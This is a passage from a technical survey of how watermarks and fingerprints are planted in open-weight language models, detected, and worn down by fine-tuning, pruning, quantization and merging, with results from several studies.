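Reading this mark is harder. In Unremovable each random number belongs to one token, so the owner can look it up. A weight inside the network affects every token, by an amount that depends on the context, and nobody can tell from ξ alone which words it favours. For a given text y, the owner therefore has to calculate how sensitive the text's probability is to each of the altered weights. The gradient ∇ log p_θ(y) contains this information. It has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as that weight increases. Multiplying each entry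 of ξ by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the products, written ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_θ(y)⟩, estimates how much the noise as a whole raised the probability of the text:

log p_{θ+ξ}(y) − log p_θ(y) ≈ ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_θ(y)⟩.

Text from the marked model tends to be text that the noise made more likely, so the sum tends to be positive. Block and colleagues divide it by σ and by the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

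ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p_θ(y)⟩ / (σ‖∇ log p_θ(y)‖).

Suppose the matrix had only two weights, with a gradient of (3, −4), a σ of 0.01 and a key of (0.02, −0.01). Multiplying each gradient entry by the matching key entry and adding the products gives 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The gradient's length is 5, so ψ is 0.10 / (0.01 × 5) = 2, a value that unmarked text exceeds about 2.3% of the time.

That percentage is exact for any text written without the key, whether by a person or another model. Independent normal numbers with the same spread have the same distribution in every direction, so ψ follows the standard normal distribution whatever the gradient is. If the estimate of the change in probability is poor for a marked text, the test may miss that text, but its false-positive rate stays the same.

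GaussMark and Unremovable are closely related. If GaussMark's noise were in the output biases, the gradient entry for a token would be the token's count in the text minus its expected count under the model. Both schemes would then detect the same pattern, an excess of tokens with a high Δ.

Computing the gradient requires a forward pass through the original model, to get the text's probability, and a backward pass as far as the altered matrix. For 1,000 tokens this took less than a second on one GPU. In principle the owner also needs the prompt that produced the text, but Block and colleagues found that the scores changed little when the prompt was wrong or partly missing. The owner has to find a suitable matrix and noise level for each model. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested GaussMark with σ set to 0.04 in the 27th block of Llama 2 7B and to 0.005 in the 20th block of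 Mistral 7B. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) used further training to strengthen GaussMark's signal.

The guarantees for both schemes hold on average over the random draw of the key, as Block and colleagues note for GaussMark, but a developer who tests many texts has only one key. For Unremovable, suppose that 30 of the 100 distinct tokens in a typical English text are words such as "the" and "of", which appear in nearly every text. About one key in 44 would by chance give these words a total Δ at least two standard deviations above zero. With such a key, a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts would flag 7% or more. Collecting more replies would not help, since the same common words would inflate the score of each one. The developer can guard against this by testing the key on a large sample of unmarked text before releasing the model.

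### A structured change to the output layer

Unremovable favours the same tokens in every context, so an outsider can work out which tokens those are by studying enough output. KGW uses a hash to choose a new green list at every step, but a model's output layer cannot compute a hash. Bakshi and colleagues designed OpenStamp to approximate KGW's changing lists by modifying only the output layer.

Just before choosing a token, a model summarises the text so far in a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. It multiplies h by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row per token, to get the logits Uh. OpenStamp adds a second matrix of the same size, so that the logits become

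(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh.

The watermark contributes the term ΔWh, which varies with the context because h does. Bakshi and colleagues build ΔW as the product of three matrices, GSP, so P acts on h first, then S, then G.

P transforms the hidden state h so that texts with similar meanings have similar values of Ph. Hidden states serve to predict the next token, so sentences with the same meaning can otherwise have quite different ones. The researchers trained P on 1.5 million pairs, each combining a hidden state with a numerical summary of the same text from a separate model built to compare meanings. As a result, the watermark tends to favour the same tokens in a paraphrase as in the original. On Llama 2 7B, OpenStamp detected 91% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 76% for a version without P.

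S selects a green list. The researchers sorted the rearranged hidden states into L = 254 clusters of similar contexts and fitted S to predict the cluster from Ph. Ideally, SPh would contain a 1 for the right cluster and zeros for the rest, but a single matrix cannot separate the clusters that sharply, so in practice it produces a mixture.

G holds the lists, one in each of its 254 columns. The secret key determines which tokens are on each list. Each list contains a fraction γ = 0.25 of the vocabulary, and a token's entry is δ = 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it isn't. If there were only three lists, A, B and C, and SPh were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the logit of a token on lists A and C would rise by 0.8, and that of a token on list B alone by 0.2.

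The developer multiplies the three matrices together once, adds the result to U and publishes the model, which has the same shape and speed as before. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) observes that ΔW has a rank of at most L, so every pattern of boosts it can produce is a mixture of the 254 lists. Unlike the added biases of Unremovable, the altered layer is essential to the model. When Bakshi and colleagues reset the layer and retrained it on 800 million tokens, the model's text still had a perplexity of 352, compared with 15 for the marked model.

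Because the lists blend into one another, counting green tokens wastes much of the signal. OpenStamp's detector instead compares how probable the text is under the marked and original models. It computes the average log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = (1/T) Σₜ log[ p_marked(xₜ | x_<t) / p_original(xₜ | x_<t) ].

A token with a probability of 10% in the original model and 12% in the marked model contributes log 1.2, or 0.18, to the score. A token whose probability falls from 10% to 9% contributes −0.11. The two models differ only in their output layer, U, so the owner can run the text through the shared layers once, then apply both versions of U. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this detector caught all of OpenStamp's marked texts, while counting green tokens caught 51%.

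The score has no p-value that holds for every text, because the average log-likelihood ratio of unmarked text depends on the kind of text. In KGW, by contrast, a share γ of the tokens should be green in any text written without the key. An idealised OpenStamp would fully select one list at each position. With γ at 0.25, δ at 1 and the model's probabilities spread over many tokens, unmarked text would average about −0.11 per token and marked text about +0.12. For texts of 200 tokens, a threshold of −0.036 would flag 1% of the unmarked ones. But in a very predictable passage, such as a standard legal notice, both models give nearly every token a probability close to 100%. The score is then close to zero whoever wrote the passage, which is above the threshold, so the detector would flag it.

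Shekhar and colleagues show that the false-positive rate has a guaranteed limit when the original model wrote the text. Let Λ be the sum of the log ratios before dividing by T, so that e^Λ is the text's probability under the marked model divided by its probability under the original. If the original model wrote the text, the average of e^Λ is exactly 1, because each text's probability under the original cancels and leaves the marked model's probabilities, which add up to 1. Since e^Λ is positive and averages 1, it reaches e^τ or more with probability at most e^(−τ). A threshold of τ = 4.6 on Λ therefore limits false positives to about 1%. The bound does not cover text from human writers or other companies' models, and a false match would harm those writers and companies. For such text, the owner has to set the threshold using unmarked text of the same kind as the text under test.

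The original U must also stay private. Anyone who has both the original and the watermarked version can subtract one from the other to get ΔW, and then remove or imitate the watermark. The developer therefore cannot use OpenStamp on a model whose unwatermarked weights it has already published. It must also run the detector itself or trust an outside examiner with the original weights. Subtraction would also expose the keys of Unremovable and GaussMark. It would not directly reveal the key of a distilled watermark, but a user who has the unmarked original has little need to remove the watermark.

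### Costs and guarantees compared

| Method | Work to plant the mark | New parts in the model | Work to test a text | Control of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | Training on about 164 million tokens | None | Counting green tokens, without a model | p-value for text from any source, if repeats count once |
| Unremovable | Drawing one random number per token | Output biases | Adding up the key's numbers, without a model | p-value for text from any source, averaged over keys |
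| GaussMark | Drawing noise for one matrix, after a search for a suitable one | None | Forward pass and partial backward pass through the original model | Exact p-value for text from any source, averaged over keys |
| OpenStamp | Fitting P and S to 1.5 million samples | None | One forward pass, with two output layers | Bound only for text from the original model |

An owner who has kept the original model can apply the log-likelihood ratio to any of these marks. Bakshi and colleagues applied it to GaussMark on Llama 2 7B, and the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 74% to 92% on the same texts. The gain can be larger for predictable text. On Python code marked with sampling-time KGW, counting green tokens detected 49% and 41% of samples from the two models they tested, while the log-likelihood ratio detected 92% and 87%. The developer in the running example could use the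 ratio to decide which services to investigate further, then use the mark's own test if it has to show an outsider how likely a false match is.

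## How further fine-tuning wears a signal down

The company in the running example trained the developer's model further on German text to improve its German. The company's engineers may never have thought about a planted signal. Whether the signal survives depends on whether the new weight changes undo the ones that planted it.

### What a single training step does

Let L(θ) be the loss on the new material, and let S(θ) be a second loss that is low when the signal is strong. For a fingerprint, S can be the loss that the developer minimised to plant it, −log p_θ(y | x). A plain training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient of L, and the learning rate η sets how far:

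θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ).

S plays no part in this step, but it changes too, by approximately

S(θ′) − S(θ) ≈ −η⟨∇S(θ), ∇L(θ)⟩.

As in GaussMark's test, the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If the result is positive, the same weight changes reduce both losses, and the step strengthens the signal. If it is negative, the step weakens the signal, and if it is zero, the signal doesn't change.

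Fine-tuning on ordinary text directly counteracts a text watermark. In the earlier example with three tokens, a watermark raised the third token's probability from 9% to 42%. If the original model estimated the frequencies well, people writing without the key still use that token about 9% of the time in this context. The gradient of the training loss for each logit is the model's probability minus the token's actual frequency, which here gives −0.24, −0.09 and +0.33. If a step with η = 0.5 could act on the logits directly, it would raise the first two by 0.12 and 0.04 and lower the third by 0.17, reducing the third token's probability from 42% to 36%. If S is the negative logarithm of that probability, the formula predicts that S rises by 0.154, and the exact rise is 0.163.

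A text watermark is, in effect, a small systematic error in the model's predictions of ordinary text, and training on ordinary text corrects it. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly explain that the watermark is lost because it is part of the gap between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which fine-tuning closes.

A secret prompt is different because it never occurs in the training text. Its answer can still change, since the same weights process every prompt. Consider one layer, which multiplies its input h by a table of weights. For a single token, the gradient entry for each weight is one entry of h times one entry of e, where e records how the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. The inner product of two such gradients therefore splits into two factors:

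⟨∇S, ∇L⟩ = (e_S · e_L)(h_S · h_L).

The second factor measures how closely the layer's input for the secret prompt resembles its input for the training text. Suppose both inputs have length 10. If they point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8, the factor is 80. If they are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02, the factor is 2, and the step does one-fortieth of the damage. A random string may well produce inputs unlike those of any German sentence, while a secret question in plain English produces more similar ones. This fits Nasery and colleagues' explanation of why random strings are durable.

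The first factor depends on how thoroughly the developer planted the fingerprint. If the model gives the first token of the answer a probability of 99%, the error on that token's logit is 0.01, compared with 0.17 at 83%. A thoroughly planted answer should therefore change less at first.

The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Both gradients change along the way, and common training software rescales the gradient separately for different weights. The formula can also miss damage that builds up slowly, because a fingerprint can look untouched for a long time and then fail quickly. If the right answer leads its only rival by 10 on the logit scale, its probability is 99.995%. If training cuts the lead to 5, the probability is still 99.3%, but if training erases the lead, the probability falls to 50%.

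This account predicts that fine-tuning will weaken a signal most in text that resembles the fine-tuning data. The studies below test the account only indirectly, because they report detection rates rather than inner products.

### Five text watermarks on one model

Gloaguen and colleagues planted five watermarks in separate copies of Llama 2 7B and fine-tuned each copy in the same ways. Four were schemes already described: distilled KGW, distilled KTH, Unremovable and GaussMark. (They left out a fifth published scheme, which uses reinforcement learning, because they could not train it to write acceptable text.)

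The fifth watermark was their own variant of distilled KGW, which they designed to last longer. They first distilled KGW into the model, then fine-tuned the model on web text until the watermark was gone. If a weight was further from its original value after the second stage than after the first, they took this as a sign that it had helped to remove the watermark. They then started again from the original model and distilled KGW into only the other weights.

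For further fine-tuning, the team used OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, and OpenMathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Training on the web text used batches of 32 passages of 512 tokens, so 500 steps covered about 8 million tokens and 2,500 steps about 41 million. The team tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 16.

To test each model, they gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 100 news articles and had it continue each article for 200 tokens. The table gives the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate, so a model with no watermark left would score about 5%.

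| Watermark | Before | Web text, LoRA, 500 steps | Web text, full, 500 steps | Web text, full, 2,500 steps | Maths, LoRA, 2,500 steps | Maths, full, 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 99% | 76% | 35% | 22% | 99% | 55% |
| Distilled KTH | 81% | 14% | 9% | 10% | 47% | 12% |
| Unremovable | 98% | 94% | 24% | 23% | 95% | 51% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 86% | 48% | 29% | 96% | 66% |
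| Distilled KGW, selected weights | 99% | 72% | 34% | 22% | 98% | 69% |

Full fine-tuning on web text badly weakened every watermark, and most of the damage came early. Distilled KGW fell from 99% to 35% within 500 steps, using about a twentieth of the text needed to distil the watermark. The learning rate was still warming up from zero during those steps. The perplexity of the model's text improved from 6.6 to 5.7, so the user had no reason to notice anything wrong.

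With 100 texts, a measured rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. They do not show that GaussMark outlasted distilled KGW after 2,500 steps. Choosing the weights carefully made no difference on web text, but it may have helped after full training on mathematics, where the rate was 69% instead of 55%.

A rate of 22% can still help trace a model. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example, the detector would flag about 110 of 500 replies from this derivative, compared with 25 of 500 from an unrelated model. With distilled KTH, at 10%, it would flag about 50.

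LoRA did less harm than full fine-tuning in every comparison in the table. This fits the gradient account, in which only the weights that training can change contribute to the inner product. But a signal can weaken even when training leaves the marked weights unchanged. The team applied LoRA only to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Unremovable's random numbers sit in the output biases, so LoRA training could not alter them. Detection still fell from 98% to 94% after 500 steps on web text, and to 62% after 2,500. The biases favoured the same tokens as before, but other layers had apparently learned to make those tokens less likely before the biases were added.

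### Faster loss in the domain of the new training

In these tests, training on mathematics weakened the signal much less than training on web text did, but the test texts were news stories. News stories resemble web pages far more than they resemble worked mathematical solutions, so the gradient account predicts this difference.

It also predicts that mathematical training should damage the watermark in mathematical answers. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on OpenMathInstruct as before, then looked for the watermarks in 200-token answers to school mathematics problems. None of the watermarks survived, including those that had remained strong in news text. The researchers note that this test is more realistic, because people who fine-tune a model for a task will mostly use it for that task.

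Bakshi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with instruction tuning. They fine-tuned marked copies of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, then tested answers to new instructions from the AlpacaEval collection, as well as news stories. Their detection rates are averages over three runs at a stricter 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | News text after instruction tuning | Answers to instructions after instruction tuning |
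|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

Distilled KGW survived instruction tuning almost intact in news text, but the detector missed it in about nine in ten of the replies that customers would see. A developer who tested only news text would overlook this loss. The miss rate varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. OpenStamp and Unremovable, which both act in the output layer, were still detected in about 70% of replies.

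The kind of text may explain some of the gap between the columns, because an answer to a precise instruction can allow less choice of wording than a news story.

If the company in the running example trained on German text, the watermark should be weakest in German replies and stronger in English ones, so the developer should send English questions on everyday subjects. This pattern is less helpful to someone who finds a German article online and wants to know whether a model wrote it.

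Bakshi and colleagues also continued training on OpenWebText with LoRA for 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. Detection in news text declined for all four schemes, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect throughout. The team found broadly the same ranking with Mistral 7B.

### A watermark in a few experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers have many small networks, called experts, instead of a single big one. A component called a router activates only a few experts for each token. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, plant a text watermark in just three experts, each in a different layer in the second half of the model.

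A secret seed selects the three experts and a fixed green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary. The developer then trains those experts with LoRA to make green tokens more probable whenever the router picks one of these experts. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, notes where the router picks a secret expert, and counts the green tokens that follow. The detector compares this count with the number expected from the unmarked model's probabilities.

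To measure durability, te Lintelo and colleagues fine-tuned two marked models on OpenWebText for 1,000 steps, using LoRA on every linear layer except the output layer. They put distilled KGW and a version of GaussMark adapted to these models through the same training. The rates below are for 300-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Watermark | OLMoE, before | OLMoE, after | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, before | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, after |
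|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoE | 95% | 60% | 92% | 66% |
| Distilled KGW | 90% | 17% | 86% | 19% |
| GaussMark, adapted | 88% | 39% | 86% | 37% |

Most of the drop in WoE's detection rate came in the first 500 steps, after which the rate levelled off. The team also fine-tuned the unmarked models in the same way, and the detector flagged only 0.8% to 1.2% of their texts, so training on web text cannot explain WoE's high detection rates.

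The difference may arise partly because an expert receives no gradient from tokens that the router sends elsewhere. In OLMoE, a single secret expert handled about 12% of tokens, so most of the new text did not train it directly. The layers that every token passes through can still learn to cancel the expert's effect, as they seem to have done with Unremovable. The method also needs a router, so it does not apply to models without one, such as Llama 2.

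Distilled KGW appears to have faded much faster in Te Lintelo and colleagues' tests than in those of Gloaguen and colleagues, where 52% of texts remained detectable after 2,500 LoRA steps on the same collection of web text. But the 52% was measured with 5% false positives allowed. Te Lintelo and colleagues allowed only 1%, used a learning rate of 0.0002, which is twenty times as high, and trained many more layers. The number of steps is a poor guide to how much a model has changed unless the learning rate, batch size and choice of trained layers are also known.

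### Conflicting results for fingerprints

Under the gradient account, secret prompts should survive further fine-tuning better than text watermarks, but published results for the same fingerprint range from complete survival to complete loss. Much of the disagreement comes from a single research group. Zhenhua Xu is the first author of both *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) and *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Each paper proposes a new fingerprint and compares it with Chain & Hash and with Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses random strings. Both papers used LoRA for the further training.

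| Paper | Model | New training material | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinGuard | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | Alpaca, ShareGPT or Dolly | 0% in all six tests | 0% in all six tests |
| KinGuard | Qwen2.5 7B | ShareGPT, 6,000 examples | 87.5% | 10% |
| KinGuard | Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly, 15,000 examples | 37.5% | 0% |
| KinGuard | Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 12.5% | 0% |
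| DNF | Mistral 7B | Dolly or UltraChat, 5,000 examples | 100% in both tests | 0% in both tests |

The figures are fingerprint success rates. Those for Instructional Fingerprinting are consistent with a set of eight secret prompts, so 12.5% is one correct answer and 87.5% is seven.

The amount of new training explains part of the spread. On Qwen2.5, the fingerprint lost more answers as the number of training examples grew. The KinGuard tests went through each collection twice, while the DNF tests used only the first 5,000 examples of each, so Mistral's perfect score came after less training. But after training on the same 6,000 conversations, the two Llama models lost every answer and Qwen2.5 lost only one. Either the model also matters, or the fingerprint was planted less deeply in some models than in others. All of them started at 100%, but a model can score 100% whether it strongly or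 only barely favors the planted answers.

The wording of the prompts may also have differed. The DNF comparison used the version of Instructional Fingerprinting that places the secret string inside a dialogue, which Jiashu Xu and colleagues had found more durable than the bare instruction. Neither paper gives the learning rate for the further training, and a difference in learning rate alone could explain much of the disagreement. Because the fingerprint scored 100% in one paper and 0% in the other, these results don't show whether it is durable or fragile in general.

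Chain & Hash did badly in both papers, but both tested its weaker form, which uses natural questions. These usually fade sooner than random strings. Russinovich and colleagues also add random tokens around each question and vary the system prompts during training, partly to make the fingerprint last, but the DNF description mentions neither step.

Russinovich and colleagues report that their fingerprint persisted in most cases after they fine-tuned models on Alpaca and on a collection of medical conversations, although heavy training weakened it. They measure success differently, by the number of trials needed for a 99% chance of at least two different correct answers, and they treat a fingerprint as lost only if that number exceeds 1,000.

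Both sides can therefore be right about the same model. Suppose that further training has reduced the probability of each of ten secret answers to 2%. An owner who asks each question once will most likely record a success rate of 0%. An owner who asks each question 35 times has a 99% chance of getting the secret answers to at least two of them.

Repeating the questions also gives an unrelated model more chances to match. At a rate of one match in 1,000 replies, an unrelated model would pass 35 rounds of ten questions about once in 23 tests, compared with once in 22,000 for a single round. Russinovich and colleagues measured a lower rate, so the real risk is lower, but an owner who plans to repeat the questions needs to measure that rate much more precisely. The owner also has to require more matches, or the test will produce more false accusations as it becomes more sensitive.

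### Stories, styles and erased facts

The two new methods in these papers plant more than a few odd pairs. For KinGuard, Xu and colleagues wrote over 300 short texts about the members of two invented families and trained the model on them for 300 passes. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the second half.

After further training, KinGuard scored between 62% and 98% on Llama 2, between 73% and 81% on Llama 3, and between 92% and 100% on Qwen2.5. Each score is the probability that a secret text gets a better match than an unrelated one, so chance alone gives 50%, and the unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. Its 62% on Llama 2 after training on Dolly is therefore barely distinguishable from no fingerprint. Instructional Fingerprinting's 37.5% on Qwen2.5 is stronger evidence, because it means the model gave three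 exact answers that an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give.

The DNF method keeps a fixed answer but hides the trigger in an ordinary request. The model gives the answer only if the prompt combines a certain style with a certain detail. In one version the prompt is computer code with a specially named variable, and in the other it is Shakespearean English with particular words. To plant each version, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on thousands of examples. These included prompts with only the style or only the detail, paired with normal answers.

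After training on Dolly, the code version kept 34% of its answers and the Shakespearean version 76%. After UltraChat, they kept 98% and 89%. Xu and colleagues conclude that rare or stylised triggers last better, as the gradient account would suggest. Their results support this only loosely, because the code prompts had the lowest perplexity of all the prompts tested, 13 under Mistral, but outlasted the natural questions of Chain & Hash, which had a perplexity of 38. One possible reason is that the DNF training included far more examples of the trigger.

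In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual approach and mark a model by making it forget certain answers. They collect 100 harmless questions that the original model answers confidently, then train a LoRA adapter to make those answers extremely improbable. The training also includes ordinary examples, which preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. The owner later checks whether a suspect model still fails to give the answers. One check requires the probability of each original answer to be below 0.001. The other uses only the written reply, which must share almost no wording with the original answer.

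The facts returned when the team trained the marked Mistral 7B on UltraChat conversations.

| Further training steps | Questions still forgotten, by probability | Questions still forgotten, by written reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 55% |
| 20,000 | 23% | 18% |

Training a model to suppress an answer often leaves much of the underlying knowledge in the weights, so the new conversations did not have to teach the facts again. Xu and colleagues regard the recovery of that knowledge as inherent to this kind of forgetting. According to the gradient account, the planted change works against what the model learned in its original training, and more training on general text tends to favour the original answers.

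A failure to answer is also weaker evidence than a strange answer, because an unrelated model may lack the facts or word them differently. The team reduces this risk by choosing questions that models tend to answer consistently and by setting the thresholds on models without the mark. Even so, an owner would need to test many unrelated models of different sizes before treating a failure to answer as a sign that a model was derived from theirs.

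### Training for longer, or for later changes

If a watermark is easy to unlearn because the model trained on it only briefly, longer training might make it harder to remove. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on the small model GPT-2 with three versions of distilled KGW. The first was trained on about 40 million tokens and the second on about 9 billion. The third also used 9 billion tokens but started from random weights, so the model learned language and the watermark together and never saw unmarked probabilities. They then fine-tuned each version for 2,500 steps and tested 1,000 texts for the watermark at a 1% false-positive rate.

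| Version | After training on web text | After training on maths |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million tokens | 47% | 48% |
| 9 billion tokens | 63% | 81% |
| 9 billion tokens, from random weights | 57% | 91% |

The longer training helped the mark survive fine-tuning on mathematics a great deal, but helped much less with fine-tuning on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned only from marked probabilities may unlearn the mark only on the new task. The test texts were again ordinary web and news prose, so the 91% does not measure how well the mark would last in mathematical answers.

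In a separate series of runs, the watermark was most durable after about 1.4 billion tokens of distillation. Longer distillation made it up to 10 percentage points easier to lose, and the results then levelled off. The version that starts from random weights also needs a finished unmarked model as its teacher, so a developer would have to train the model twice.

These figures are also hard to apply to larger models. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detection rate for the 40-million-token watermark in GPT-2 was still 73% after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text. For a watermark in Llama 2 7B distilled on about four times as many tokens, the rate fell to 22% after the same number of steps.

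*PRO* (2025) trains the rule that selects favoured tokens together with the model, so that the model can learn the pattern more easily. It also disturbs the weights during training and penalises any loss of detectability, which pushes the model towards a watermark that small weight changes do not destroy. However, fine-tuning moves the weights in a consistent direction, so a model that withstands random disturbances can still lose its watermark to fine-tuning changes of the same size.

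*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) combines a fingerprint with a text watermark. The model is trained to watermark its replies only in one secret domain, such as French text. To check for the fingerprint, the owner asks ordinary questions in French and looks for the watermark's statistical bias in the answers. No single secret answer has to survive fine-tuning, and the owner can collect more replies if the bias has weakened. Fine-tuning on English text should also affect the bias less directly, because the bias appears only in French. Fine-tuning on French text would be harder to withstand, so the owner would do well to pick a domain that few customers will train on.

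### Reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The best available comparison of the two, in *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), concerns an unusual kind of planted signal.

In this setting, one company trains a model with scores that a second company's model assigns to its answers. To be able to prove this later, the second company adds up to 5 points out of 100 for certain harmless habits and subtracts up to 5 for the alternatives. For example, it may favor mathematics solutions that close with "Therefore" over those that close with "So", or programs that solve a problem from the top down over those that build up from small cases. The trained model picks up these habits, and the second company tests for them by asking it questions.

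Li and colleagues measured the signal as how much more often the marked model's correct answers showed the preferred habit than those of a matching unmarked model. They then trained both models for another 1,024 steps, either on ordinary conversations or with reinforcement learning from a scorer with no hidden preference.

| Model and test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
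|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, closing word, GSM8K problems | 43.6 points | 39.2 points | 43.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B, closing word, SVAMP problems | 64.9 points | 58.4 points | 65.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, four solution methods | 15.4 points | 15.2 points | 18.7 points |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the closing-word habit by about a tenth, and reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. The solution methods survived both. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that ways of solving a problem are harder to overwrite than surface habits. The methods may also have survived because the training conversations contained few programming or geometry problems.

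The gradient account may explain why reinforcement learning weakened the signal less. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on other writers' text, which lacks its planted habits, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers, which show them. If a scorer gives solutions the same average score whether they close with "Therefore" or "So", the updates for and against each word roughly cancel out. A text watermark might benefit too, because the model's own answers would contain the favoured tokens, but this experiment did not include one.

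The training recipe also gave the signal some protection. Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for drifting too far from a reference model, to keep it from exploiting flaws in the scoring. Li and colleagues used the marked model as the reference, as someone who downloaded it normally would, so the penalty pulled the model back towards probabilities that contained the planted signal. A user who trains without such a penalty, or for many more steps, would remove that protection.

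## Pruning, quantization and merging

Besides training the model on German text, the company in the running example merged it with a mathematics model and stored the result at lower precision. Neither change trains the model on unmarked text, so neither weakens a watermark the way fine-tuning does.

### Why compression usually spares a signal

A layer multiplies its inputs X by a table of weights W. The more careful pruning and quantization methods look for a cheaper table Ŵ that gives nearly the same results on sample texts. They try to minimise

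‖WX − ŴX‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the old results and the new ones. If the developer has planted a signal, W already contains it, so these methods try to reproduce the marked model's results, signal included. Gloaguen and colleagues give this as the reason that watermarks survive compression.

Simple rounding uses no sample texts, but it also tends to keep the signal. Suppose a four-bit grid has steps of 0.02 and planting the signal raised every weight in a layer by 0.003. A weight that went from 0.120 to 0.123 rounds to 0.12 either way, so its change disappears. A weight that went from 0.128 to 0.131 rounds to 0.14 instead of 0.12, so its change grows to 0.02. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, 15% of them cross a rounding boundary and change by 0.02, so the average change is still 0.003. Rounding adds an error to each weight, but much of this error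 cancels out when the layer adds up thousands of products.

The gradient account of fine-tuning leads to the same conclusion. Rounding errors have no particular relation to ∇S, the gradient of the signal's loss, so their effects on the signal mostly cancel out, while the effects of many training steps add up.

Cruder pruning offers less protection. The simplest method removes the smallest weights, regardless of their inputs. Suppose one weight is 0.01 with a typical input of 50, and another is 0.1 with a typical input of 1. The first contributes 0.5 to the result and the second only 0.1, yet pruning by size removes the first. A method called Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input, so it would remove the second. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that pruning by size therefore disturbs a model more than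 Wanda does when both remove the same share of weights.

### Text watermarks after compression

Gloaguen and colleagues compressed the same five watermarked copies of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned. They used two 8-bit quantization methods, three 4-bit quantization methods, and three unstructured pruning methods that use sample texts. The table gives the range of detection rates across methods, at a 5% false-positive rate.

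| Watermark | Before | 8 bits | 4 bits | 20% of weights pruned | 50% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled KGW | 99% | 99% | 98–99% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Distilled KTH | 81% | 76–85% | 77–78% | 85–88% | 76–89% |
| Unremovable | 98% | 99% | 98–99% | not tested | not tested |
| GaussMark | 99% | 96–99% | 95–97% | 98% | 91–97% |
| Distilled KGW, selected weights | 99% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 99% |

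Most of these differences are within the margin of error for 100 texts. The team did not prune Unremovable, because current pruning software is not designed for the biases that this scheme adds. GaussMark fell the most, to 91% when one method pruned half the weights. That pruning also raised the median perplexity of its text from 7.5 to more than 10, so a user might well notice the poorer text before the owner had trouble finding the watermark. The team did not quantize below 4 bits or prune more than half the weights, because doing so made the text too poor.

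*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* reports that the watermark that appears only in one secret domain, such as French, also remained detectable after 20% and 50% of the weights were pruned with Wanda or another method, SparseGPT.

MarkTune, the strengthened version of GaussMark, is an exception. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model at a 1% false-positive rate. Quantization to 8 bits cut detection from 96.4% to 75.4%, and pruning 20% of the weights with Wanda cut it to 83.8%. The text remained about as fluent, with perplexity rising from 5.04 to 5.27 after quantization and to 5.49 after pruning.

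The stricter threshold accounts for part of the gap. MarkTune uses GaussMark's score ψ, so the threshold is 2.33 at a 1% false-positive rate and 1.64 at 5%. If the scores of marked texts have the same spread as those of unmarked texts, detection rates of 96.4% and 75.4% imply average scores of about 4.13 and 3.01. With those averages, the detection rates at the 5% threshold would be 99% and 91%. GaussMark's detection rate fell from 99% to 96% when Gloaguen and colleagues used the same kind of 8-bit quantization, so most of the apparent gap disappears.

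Still, the average score fell from 4.13 to 3.01, a loss of about a quarter of the signal, and other schemes pass the strict test. Bakshi and colleagues also allowed only 1% false positives, and detection stayed high at both 8 and 4 bits for OpenStamp and the schemes they compared it with. The cause is more likely to be the scheme or the model than the compression method, because Zhao and colleagues followed the procedure of Gloaguen and colleagues. MarkTune's training may produce finely coordinated weight changes that rounding disturbs more than it disturbs plain random noise, or the smaller Qwen model may be more sensitive. Testing GaussMark under the same compression on the same model would help to separate these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues did not report such a test.

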